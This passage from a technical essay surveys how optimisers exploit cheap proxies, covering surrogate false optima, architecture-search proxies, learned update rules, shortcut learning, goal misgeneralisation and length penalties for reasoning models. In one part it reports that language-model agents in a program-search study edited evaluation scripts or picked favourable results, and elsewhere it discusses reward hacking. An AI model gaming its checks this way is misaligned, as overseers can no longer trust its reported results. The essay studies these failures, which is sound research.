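where x is the depth. It peaks at 4.5 metres, with a predicted score of about 5.1. If the true score there is 1, the peak is a *false optimum*, a best point that exists only in the surrogate. An evolutionary algorithm guided by this surrogate would move its whole population towards 4.5 metres, and further generations would only bring it closer.

In *A Framework for Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that an evolutionary algorithm converged to the wrong place on two standard test problems when its surrogate had false optima. Their remedy was to keep calculating true scores during the search, either for some candidates in every generation or for all candidates in some generations. The algorithm uses these scores to update the surrogate, and calculates them more often when the surrogate seems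 less accurate. They tested the method on further problems, including an aerodynamic design.

In the example, one simulation at 4.5 metres would reveal the mistake. A cubic curve through all four points peaks at about 2.8 metres, with a predicted score of 3.9, and the engineer could simulate that design next. The simulation at 4.5 metres is useful because it tests the surrogate where the search went. Another simulation between 0 and 2 metres, where the surrogate already fits well, might have left the false optimum in place.

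Checking candidates against the true objective during the search can redirect it before the evaluation budget runs out. If a proxy screens the candidates and only the finalists are checked, the finalists may all lie near a false optimum, and the check can't supply a good one. Checks during the search are particularly important in evolutionary algorithms because each generation starts from the candidates that the surrogate scored well in the previous one.

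### Ranking networks without training them

Architecture search offers clear figures on the trade-off between a proxy's speed and its correlation with accuracy, because researchers have trained thousands of networks and published their final accuracy. Researchers can then rank the same networks with a new proxy. *Rank correlation* measures how well the proxy's ranking agrees with the ranking by accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1.

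The obvious proxy is a short training run, perhaps on smaller images or with a smaller version of the network. In *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) tried much faster "zero-cost" proxies, which score a network before any training, using one small batch of data. One family of these proxies estimates how much removing each connection would change the network's output or error, then adds up the estimates.

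On the NAS-Bench-201 benchmark, the best zero-cost proxy had a rank correlation of 0.82 with final accuracy. EcoNAS, a proxy based on shortened training, reached 0.61 and took about a thousand times as much computation. The faster proxy was therefore also the more accurate one, but this advantage depended on the set of networks. The zero-cost proxies had much weaker correlations on NAS-Bench-101, which contains a different set.

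Taojiannan Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics*, found that an even simpler proxy, the number of parameters in a network, was competitive for ranking architectures. Counting parameters requires neither data nor running the network. They also found that several elaborate proxies relied largely on network size, and became much less accurate when ranking networks with similar numbers of parameters.

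Maximising parameter count without limit would risk an extremal failure of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe. A benchmark's designers limit the size of its networks, and the largest may well be among the better ones. In an open-ended search, a larger network would always score higher on the proxy, whether or not the extra parameters improved its accuracy.

The elaborate proxies may still be useful in combination. Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, compared 13 proxies on 28 tasks and found that they contained much complementary information. Giving all 13 to a surrogate that also learned from trained networks improved its predictions by up to 42 per cent. The proxies then help predict accuracy, and the search doesn't have to maximise any one of them.

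### Programs written by language models

In newer evolutionary searches, a language model writes the altered copies. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this method to find programs for mathematical problems, and its successor AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, extended it to larger programs. AlphaEvolve can test a program on easy cases first and run slower tests only if the results are promising. It also runs evaluations asynchronously, so evaluation-time bias could arise there too, though how strongly it affects such a search is an open question.

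Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used language models to design programs for 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The program must find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. A program that is fast with 100 variables may be very slow with more than 1,000, but large tests take a lot of computing time. The researchers therefore started with problems of up to 640 variables and a nominal limit of one minute. Promising programs went on to tests with up to 1,280 variables and five minutes, and the best to tests with up to 2,560 variables and 30 minutes.

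The researchers also needed a way to rank programs that had reached different stages. An expert wrote one objective that used results on smaller problems to predict how much work a program would need at 2,000 variables. It ranked one program second out of 414, although that program had been tested only up to 320 variables. The program's results followed a smooth curve almost perfectly, so the objective relied on the curve far beyond the data. Another program had solved most test problems with 1,810 variables but ranked only sixth.

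Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to have a language model write many objectives and to combine their rankings, giving more weight to objectives that were recent and to those whose rankings agreed with the others. The combined ranking put the barely tested program 172nd. Agreement is an imperfect safeguard because objectives that share a mistake also agree with each other, and the same language model wrote most of them. The search selected among objectives as well as programs, but it used agreement and age instead of speed, so it doesn't show whether faster objectives tend to displace slower ones.

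Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with different objectives to see how much the choice mattered. They measured success by the largest problem size at which a program solved more than half of the test cases. The starting program reached 453 variables.

| Objective | Largest size solved | New programs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at 320 variables | 453 | 62 |
| Expert's prediction, run 1 | 2,560 | 166 |
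| Expert's prediction, run 2 | 640 | 166 |
| Combined objectives | 1,280 | 166 |

The success rate at 320 variables was quick to measure, but optimising it led to no progress. The starting program could already solve problems of that size, so a better program would score hardly any higher. Despite its bias towards smooth curves, the expert's prediction did much better in one run, which produced the fastest program in the study at 2,560 variables. That program took a median of 497,000 steps, compared with 655,000 for the best program from the combined objectives. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and a second run with the expert's objective got no further than 640 variables. There were too few runs to establish which objective is better on average.

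A better ranking also doesn't stop programs from interfering with their own evaluation. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues' language-model agents sometimes changed the evaluation scripts or selected favourable results. The researchers therefore set the steps of the search in advance and limited what each agent could change.

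## Learned update rules trained on short runs

Zhang and colleagues scored their programs on small problems because large ones took too long to run. Researchers who train update rules make a similar compromise. They want a rule that leaves a network with the lowest possible loss, or error on its data, after a full training run of perhaps 50,000 steps. Full runs take too much computation for most of them, so they score the rule on runs of a few hundred or a few thousand steps. The loss after the short run is a proxy for the target, which is the loss after the full run.

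In its simplest form, gradient descent changes each weight by a fixed formula:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A standard update rule uses a formula to compute the change to each weight from the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the weight, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. A learned update rule replaces this formula with a small neural network. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a common design with fewer than 200 parameters. For each weight, the network takes in the gradient and running averages of earlier gradients, and its output determines the change.

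Two nested loops train the rule. In the inner loop, the rule trains a network on some task, such as classifying small images. The outer loop measures the network's loss and adjusts the rule to reduce it:

outer loss = average over tasks of (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_T) / T

where loss_t is the network's loss after t steps and T, the length of the run, is called the *horizon*. Some researchers use only the final loss instead of the average. Moudgil and colleagues made 100,000 adjustments, with 50 inner steps for each. If every adjustment had needed a complete run of 50,000 steps, the same training would have taken a thousand times as long.

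### Why short runs favour small learning rates

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that a short horizon favours learning rates that are too small for a long run. They analysed a simple loss shaped like a long valley, steep across and nearly flat along its length. Each step uses a noisy estimate of the lowest point's position, much as a network learns from a small random batch of examples.

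If the rule uses no momentum (a running average of past steps), their equations reduce to one line for each direction:

next excess loss = (1 − αh)² × excess loss + ½ · h · (αh)² · σ²

Here α is the learning rate, h is the curvature, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the excess loss is the average loss minus the minimum achievable loss. The first term shrinks the existing excess, and the second adds excess from new noise.

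Suppose h is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the shallow one, and σ² is 1/h, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The excess loss starts at 0.5 in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one.

| Learning rate | Steps | Steep | Shallow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.084 | 0.980 | 1.064 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 1.318 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 0.026 | 0.549 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.505 |
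| 1 for 250 steps, then 0.1 | 300 | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.035 |

With a learning rate of 1, each step in the steep direction moves to the latest noisy estimate of the minimum, so the excess loss there stays at 0.5. A rate of 0.1 averages over many estimates and removes most of that excess within 10 steps. But in the shallow direction it removes only 0.2 per cent of the excess per step, compared with 2 per cent at a rate of 1. The total excess loss is therefore lower with a rate of 0.1 for about the first 40 steps, and higher after that.

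The best of these schedules uses the large rate for the first 250 steps and ends with the small one. It finishes with about a fifteenth of the loss that either fixed rate leaves, but a 10-step test would reject it because over those steps it is identical to the large fixed rate. Choosing whichever rate gives the lowest loss on the next step, and repeating this 300 times, leaves a total loss of about 0.8, which is worse than either fixed rate.

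The bias arises only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. Wu and colleagues show that looking one step ahead is optimal if the curvature and noise are the same in every direction. It is also optimal without noise, provided the momentum is tuned as well as the learning rate.

A proxy can be improved without taking longer to evaluate. After 30 steps, the small rate has a total of 0.97 and the large rate 1.05, so the small rate looks better, although the large rate does better in a long run. But 10 steps at the large rate followed by 20 at the small one, the same number of steps, give 0.82. The small steps at the end remove the noise that hid the large rate's progress in the shallow direction. Wu and colleagues found something similar in a version with 1,000 directions. Small learning rates looked best when they measured the loss immediately, but larger ones looked best when they first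 ran another 50 steps with a falling learning rate.

### From the valley to real networks

In the 1,000-direction version, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum over 250 steps. A schedule optimised for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25, the best fixed settings reached 42.19, and settings chosen one step at a time reached 63.86.

They then trained a small network to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Its learning rate followed the schedule

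α_t = α₀ / (1 + t/5000)^β

and the outer loop adjusted the starting rate α₀ and the exponent β to minimise the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The best β at a horizon of 100 was more than a hundred times as large as at 20,000. To see why this matters, take a β of 100. Over 100 steps it cuts the learning rate to about a seventh, which may be a sensible way to reduce noise before the run ends. After 20,000 steps it has divided the rate by 5¹⁰⁰, and learning has long since stopped.

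Wu and colleagues ran each schedule for 20,000 steps. The schedule chosen at a horizon of 100 steps finished with a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule chosen at 20,000. The gap in classification error was smaller, but the network trained with the short-horizon schedule was still badly undertrained.

They also adjusted the learning rate during training on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, looking just five steps ahead. The rate quickly fell to very low values wherever it started. They tried to remove the noise by using the same batch of examples for all five steps, but the rate then became so high that training was unstable.

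Wu and colleagues deliberately optimised the short-run loss thoroughly. In early trials with a weaker outer loop, the settings sometimes got stuck at values that happened to work well over long runs. The researchers warn against relying on this, because improving the outer loop would then make the final network worse. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimised too far against their reward models.

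### When a longer horizon did not help

*Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) tested how much this bias matters in practice. Its method adjusted the learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) while a network trained. The usual version made an adjustment every 10 steps, based on the previous five. For comparison, another version based each adjustment on the whole run, then restarted training with the new settings.

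Training was shortened to keep the computation manageable, to 200 steps on three small tables of numerical data and 1,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The table gives the median test loss across 60 random starting settings. Lower is better, but the scales differ between datasets.

| Dataset | Settings never adjusted | Five-step horizon | Full horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Energy | 17 | 10 | 7.3 |
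| Kin8nm (× 1,000) | 63 | 53 | 31 |
| UCI Power | 80 | 33 | 22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.2 | 0.434 | 0.436 |

Using the full horizon helped substantially on the three tabular datasets but made no real difference on Fashion-MNIST. Clarke and colleagues speculate that the simpler datasets more closely resemble Wu and colleagues' valley, while on Fashion-MNIST the search gets stuck in equally good local optima at any horizon.

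The comparison doesn't isolate the horizon, however, because the full-horizon version used 30 to 50 times as much computation. On the tabular datasets, the five-step version made only 20 adjustments, each typically changing the learning rate by at most about 12 per cent. The random starting rates ranged over five orders of magnitude, so it may have had too few adjustments to correct a bad start. In their main experiments, Clarke and colleagues trained on these datasets without splitting them into batches. If they did the same here, there was none of the batch noise that Wu and colleagues' explanation requires.

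On the full 4,000-step version of UCI Energy, the result reversed. The full horizon had a mean error of 5.2, compared with 0.93 for the five-step horizon, despite using about 30 times the computation. That was enough for only 30 adjustments, while the five-step version made 400. On Fashion-MNIST, a 200-step horizon did slightly worse than a five-step one with the same total computation (0.400 against 0.386). As with dairy cattle, frequent selection on a less accurate measure can bring faster progress than occasional selection on a better one.

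### What long runs cost

Training a rule on longer runs takes more computation per adjustment and makes each adjustment less reliable. The most direct way to improve a rule is to calculate how a small change in it would affect every later step. Over 2,000 steps, a small difference that grows by 1 per cent per step becomes more than 400 million times larger, while one that shrinks by 1 per cent per step almost disappears.

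Many researchers therefore use *evolution strategies*, which make small random changes to the rule, run each altered version, and move the rule towards the changes that gave a lower loss. This avoids tracing effects back through the run, but the rule cannot improve until every altered version has finished its run.

Moudgil and colleagues use *persistent evolution strategies*, which divide the run into segments and adjust the rule after each. With segments of 50 steps, a 2,000-step run yields 40 adjustments instead of one. The method carries the half-trained network over to the next segment and keeps a running total of the random changes, so it can credit a late improvement to an early change. That total also makes the estimates noisier. If the random changes are independent, the total's standard deviation after 40 segments is about six times its value after one. The method corrects the bias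 from dividing a run into segments, but gives no information about what would happen after the run ends.

### VeLO and its successors

In 2022, Luke Metz and colleagues at Google developed VeLO, a learned update rule that also sets its own learning rate. Moudgil and colleagues, who developed a competing system, report that Metz's team trained VeLO on the final loss, with runs of 200,000 steps. This took 4,000 months on Google's TPU chips, or about ten times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

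VeLO outperformed Adam, the standard hand-written rule, on a wide variety of tasks, but its advantage did not extend to models with more than about 600 million parameters. A long horizon brings the proxy closer to the target only in run length, and the training tasks can still be too small or too unlike the ones that matter.

The learned update rule Celo2 took 4.5 hours to train on one graphics processor. Its training runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, with half shorter than about 450, and its four training tasks used images of 8 by 8 pixels. Even so, when Moudgil and colleagues used it to train an image classifier for 50,000 steps, it matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

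Although Celo2 was trained on such short runs, it avoids much of the problem that Wu and colleagues analysed because it does not learn the quantity that short runs distort most. It rescales every update to a standard size and leaves the user to set the learning rate and how it falls during training. Moudgil and colleagues usually tried seven learning rates for each task. Users therefore do some of the evaluation that would otherwise happen when the rule is trained, although hand-written rules need the same tuning.

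Learned update rules are still biased towards short runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues point out in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) that every training run normally starts from a new random network, so the rule is trained far more on early steps than on late ones. Their method, ELO, saves the network from the point in a run where its loss was lowest, and often starts the next run from there. By resuming from a saved network 90 per cent of the time, they reached step 91,221 with no single stretch longer than 2,000 steps.

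Resuming this often made training unstable, because an untrained rule makes errors that build up over a long run. Huang and colleagues therefore had the rule imitate a hand-written one at first, and reduced the imitation as training went on. Imitation alone produced much of the improvement, and resuming added a gain that grew later in the run. With both, Celo2 achieved a lower loss than Muon, a strong recent hand-written rule, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was better at 1.3 billion.

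Huang and colleagues met the same problem again when they chose how often to resume. They first ran a quick check, training a small image classifier for 10,000 steps, which worked best when they resumed 10 per cent of the time. They used this check only to narrow the choice to three values, and settled on 80 per cent after training the 124-million-parameter language model for about 19,000 steps, which favoured resuming much more often. The two tests also differ in task and model size, so training length may not explain the whole disagreement. The 124-million-parameter result is a slightly generous test of ELO, since they used that model to choose the setting.

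### How a program search found Lion

An update rule can also be a short program instead of a neural network. In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary algorithm to search for one. It started from AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and repeatedly altered lines of the program. They scored each candidate by briefly training a small model on a reduced dataset, which took less than 20 minutes on one chip. The tasks they cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 chips.

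The search often kept improving on the small tasks after it had stopped improving on larger ones. Chen and colleagues tested programs from two searches on a task about 500 times larger. In one search, results on the larger task began to decline about 15 per cent of the way through, while the score on the small task kept rising. In the other, the decline began at about 90 per cent, and that search found a better program.

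They responded with a series of increasingly demanding tests. Programs that did well in the search went on to a task about ten times larger, and those that beat the standard rule there went on to one about a hundred times larger. The researchers then removed lines that made little difference. The result, Lion, keeps one running average m of past gradients g:

change in weight = −learning rate × sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

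After updating the weights, Lion updates its momentum, m, with the new gradient. Apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the same amount in each step because Lion uses only the sign of the computed update. Lion outperformed AdamW on many image tasks and did about as well or better on language, but it had little or no advantage with small batches.

The staged tests, like the screening scheme for car designs, can't recover a good candidate that the search has already discarded. In the valley example, a 10-step test would discard the best schedule. Lion's search avoided that particular mistake because, as with Celo2, the learning-rate schedule came from outside the program. But the search shrank the model, the data and the number of steps together, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gap was due to short runs.

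### A budget or a preference?

In all these studies, researchers chose short runs because doing enough long ones would have taken too much compute. The outer loop minimised the loss it was given, and small learning rates do give a low loss after five or 100 steps. It did not choose between a quick objective and a slow one. VeLO's developers had much more compute and used a much longer horizon, while Huang and colleagues extended theirs once they found a way to do it with a manageable amount of compute. Compute limits therefore determined the objective, but through the researchers' decisions. This is more like the bridge engineer's use of a formula than the selection of a red-seeking agent under a time limit.

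The full-length UCI Energy experiment comes closest to showing an objective being selected because it takes little compute to evaluate. A process that kept whichever version gave the better final network would have kept the five-step horizon, because quick evaluation allowed many more adjustments. Clarke and colleagues expect that the full horizon would improve with more adjustments, though this would take an enormous amount of computation. But they set both horizons themselves. A direct test of this kind of selection would let an outer optimiser choose its own horizon within a fixed compute budget, then repeat the search with long runs made to use no more of the budget than short ones.

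## What trained networks pick up when a cheap cue is available

In the studies of update rules, researchers chose short runs as the substitute, but a network can also learn a substitute that nobody chose. A network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds can use the bird's appearance or the background, because most photographs of waterbirds also show water. The bird's appearance is the *core feature*. The background is a *shortcut feature*, which gives the right answer on most training images but the wrong one for a duck in a field.

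### Ease of extraction against reliability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The two are hard to separate in photographs, so they built artificial datasets in which they could set each independently.

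Every example belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden numbers, z₁ for the shortcut and z₂ for the core feature. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which the sign of its number matches the class. The network sees only a list of 100 values:

input = a₁ · z₁ · w₁ + a₂ · z₂ · w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are random directions, and the amplification a sets how large each feature appears. A larger a₁ makes the shortcut more available without making it more reliable.

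The core feature always had a predictivity of 90 per cent. If the shortcut's is 85 per cent, the best possible classifier gives the core number about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut number, and is right about 91 per cent of the time. Hermann and colleagues measured how far a trained network departed from this ideal:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

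The bias runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as the data justify. When both features were 90 per cent reliable, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less reliable, and in one example the bias reached 0.53. Some of these tests amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature, but in a version with pictures, a standard image network was biased towards the less reliable cue when one object covered only four times as many pixels as the other.

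Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, had very little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

To explain the difference, Hermann and colleagues used the *neural tangent kernel*, a measure of how much training on one example changes a network's output on another. For very wide networks, it approximately determines what the network learns. In a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, they found that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

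a · μ

where μ is the average distance of the feature's number from zero within a class, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 90 per cent corresponds to a μ of 1.28, 85 per cent to 1.04 and 60 per cent to 0.25. An 85 per cent shortcut therefore overtakes the core feature once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large, while a 60 per cent shortcut needs about five times. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal.

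The proof assumes that examples within a class hardly vary and approximates the ReLU kernel with a simpler formula. Even then, the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards. The formula predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

On photographs of birds, the researchers kept the bird 99 per cent predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on images where bird and background pointed to different labels fell much further than the best classifier's would have. Reliability can't explain this gap, but attributing all of it to availability for that reason alone would be circular. The researchers therefore also changed the images directly, and accuracy on the conflicting images improved when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or turned the background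 grey.

### Which feature the network learns first

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for a linear model in which the core feature is always right. The shortcut dominates if

shortcut strength × (2p − 1) > core strength

where p is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the right answer. With balanced classes, 2p − 1 is the correlation between the two. A shortcut that is right 95 per cent of the time needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time needs to be five times as strong. Strength makes up for a weak correlation much more readily here than speed does when a search picks a single winner, where extra candidates soon add very little.

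If this model trains on squared error for long enough, it will rely on the core feature alone, because that feature predicts the label without error. The condition therefore describes an early lead that may not last. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed such a reversal on coloured handwritten digits. The network learned the colour quickly, but the digit's shape later became dominant. Adding noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, and training on smaller batches weakened it.

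In their theory, training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours core features, assuming the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) finds that stochastic gradient descent, the small-batch method, prioritises a shortcut in one simple problem. The two results may be compatible, since a network doesn't always end up relying on the feature it learns first.

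*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) offers a reason for such reversals. Once the network has learned the shortcut thoroughly, examples that fit it produce hardly any error and so barely change the weights. The few examples that contradict the shortcut then have more influence, which may be enough for a capable model to learn the core feature.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* predicts a similar switch as the amount of data grows. It adds the length of a rule to the length of the corrections needed to recover the training labels from it. A shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time needs about 0.47 bits of correction per example, so a perfect rule that takes 900 more bits to describe has the shorter total length after about 1,900 examples. More data doesn't always help, because complicated cues that are still unreliable can also become worth learning.

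An early lead can also persist. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters, most of which fit the shortcut. The networks learn features of large clusters faster. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, a cluster's influence on the finished network is

influence = πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. With m at 1 and V at 0.5, a cluster with 45 per cent of the data has an influence of 0.47, and one with 5 per cent has 0.09. If V is only 0.01, the figures are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance nearly disappears.

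This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have little bias. The formula describes the best linear fit to the data, so the network relies on the large clusters only as much as minimising squared error requires. Lim and colleagues also found, in tests on real image datasets, that shortcuts were more available and less reliable than core features.

None of this evidence concerns computing time. A feedforward network takes the same time to run whichever feature it uses, so a shortcut can be easier to learn without being faster to compute.

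### Circuits that need smaller weights

Solutions that take equally long to run can still need weights of different sizes, and weight decay penalises large weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used this to explain *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples, fails on new ones, and much later learns to answer the new ones correctly too. Their main task was to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113.

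A network can contain one *circuit*, or internal mechanism, that memorises the answers and another that does the arithmetic. Once all the training answers are right, the network can reduce its loss further only by giving them more confidently. This requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore strengthens the more *efficient* circuit, the one that produces the same confidence with smaller weights, and weakens the other.

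The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but the arithmetic circuit doesn't, so the two should be equally efficient at some critical amount of data. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had already learned the arithmetic and training them further on only part of the same data. Below a certain amount of data, accuracy on new sums fell from perfect to almost zero, at every strength of weight decay they tried. They also looked for networks that settled between the two circuits near the critical point, and at least six of 200 runs ended at middling accuracy.

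The reversal is good evidence that a solution's efficiency can decide whether it survives training. But with plenty of data, the efficient circuit was the one that did the arithmetic. The memorising circuit appeared first because it was faster to learn, but training later replaced it because it needed larger weights.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, so efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Arithmetic tasks are also unusual in having two distinct kinds of solution with nothing in between. And smaller weights don't make the network faster, since it performs the same number of multiplications.

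### Replacing a long calculation with a short one

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence. Suppose a lamp is off at first, and each of 100 symbols either flips its switch or leaves it alone. A transformer can find the lamp's final state by counting the flips in one layer and checking whether the total is odd. Updating the state after every symbol would take 100 steps.

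Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that every system with a finite number of states has such a shortcut. A network can combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about seven rounds for 100 symbols. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems. For every system, the best run exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind.

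Accuracy on the lamp problem fell when the proportion of flips changed or the sequences were longer. On average, half the symbols in training were flips, so even among a million sequences, hardly any would have had more than 75 flips. A network that has learned which totals are odd only up to 75 can't reliably classify 80. Accuracy varied with the number of flips, as expected under this explanation. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every symbol, stayed accurate throughout.

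The transformers probably used shortcuts because they could do only limited sequential computation. Sixteen layers can't practically perform 100 updates one after another, as the step-by-step method would require. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down intermediate results and concentrate on recent symbols, the models learned the step-by-step method and remained accurate on the changed and longer sequences. The two changes were made together, so we can't tell whether writing down intermediate results would have been enough on its own.

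The shortcut of counting flips gives the right answer for any sequence, provided the network correctly classifies every total as odd or even. The networks failed because they learned this shortcut incompletely.

### Running past the coin

In all these examples, the network classifies or calculates. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar effect in the goals that agents pursue. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the far right.

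When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified. To identify that goal, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time, so it was moving right rather than heading for the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them.

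Moving right may well be easier to learn than finding a coin, but the training data also did not distinguish the two. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. At 2 per cent, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most 2 per cent of its reward. If moving right was easier to learn, this very small loss was enough to outweigh most of that advantage.

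*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level. Agents trained this way also found coins elsewhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to pursue the coin after further, unrewarded experience of levels where the coin had moved. Its training method was designed to extend concepts to new situations, so the extra experience alone may not be enough.

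Ambiguity explains why training did not correct the wrong goal, but not why the agent learned that particular goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Colour and shape had been equally reliable cues in training, so some other difference, perhaps ease of learning, must have favoured colour.

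A third experiment further supports the idea that agents can keep following an easy cue when it conflicts with the reward. The agents had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, agents still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. However, going to the corner brought them close to the cheese, so the habit may have lost them little reward.

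Evaluation time can't explain these results either, because these agents were feedforward networks. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation doesn't require an agent to be an inner optimiser, and their experiments don't show that these agents were.

### When longer reasoning lowers the reward

Running time does vary in reasoning models, the language models that write out their working before they answer. Each extra token, a word or part of a word, takes more computation. Developers sometimes train these models with a length penalty, a practical counterpart of the time penalties discussed in theory. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common form:

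reward = 1 − γ × number of tokens, if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows invented cases in which γ is 0.0001.

| Problem | Tokens | Chance of a correct answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, long reasoning | 1,000 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Easy, short reasoning | 200 | 84% | 0.82 |
| Hard, long reasoning | 5,000 | 60% | 0.30 |
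| Hard, short reasoning | 200 | 35% | 0.34 |

Training would favour long reasoning on both problems if there were no penalty. The penalty means that short reasoning receives more reward on both, even though it lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points on the easy problem and 25 on the hard one. As with the red-seeking agent under a time limit, training favours the less accurate method only because the more accurate one takes longer.

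Such losses happen in practice. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often reduces performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several remedies. Some developers make the penalty more lenient for long answers, apply it only under certain conditions, or adjust it during training based on the model's accuracy. Others state a length in the prompt and reward the model for keeping to it.

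Reasoning can also get shorter without a stated penalty on length. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model rewarded for labelling posts correctly. Its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often consisted of an almost empty explanation followed by "True" or "False". The researchers also adjusted their training method to reduce a length-related bias, so there may have been some unintended pressure on length.

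In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained to predict which of two research ideas would do better, with a reward based on the final answer and the format. After about 24,000 training steps, its responses suddenly became much longer and its reward dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, with no reasoning, and the reward returned to roughly its earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking. But if the model predicts as well without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning may never have contributed much to its answers.

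Given these cases, it is risky to attribute every loss of reasoning to a length penalty. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the penalty and compare accuracy on problems where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model has adopted a shortcut or stopped too early.

There is little direct evidence about how length penalties affect the legibility of reasoning. The content-moderation model gave labels with almost no explanation, but it had no stated length penalty. A penalty on tokens could make reasoning easier to follow by removing repetition, or harder to follow by encouraging abbreviations and missing steps. If the answer is correct and the length is the same, clear and unclear reasoning receive the same reward.

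## Rewards chosen because they are quick to check

A reward for correct answers needs a way of checking them, and reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of checks. The language model writes several answers to each question, the check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the adjustment for each answer depends on its

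advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

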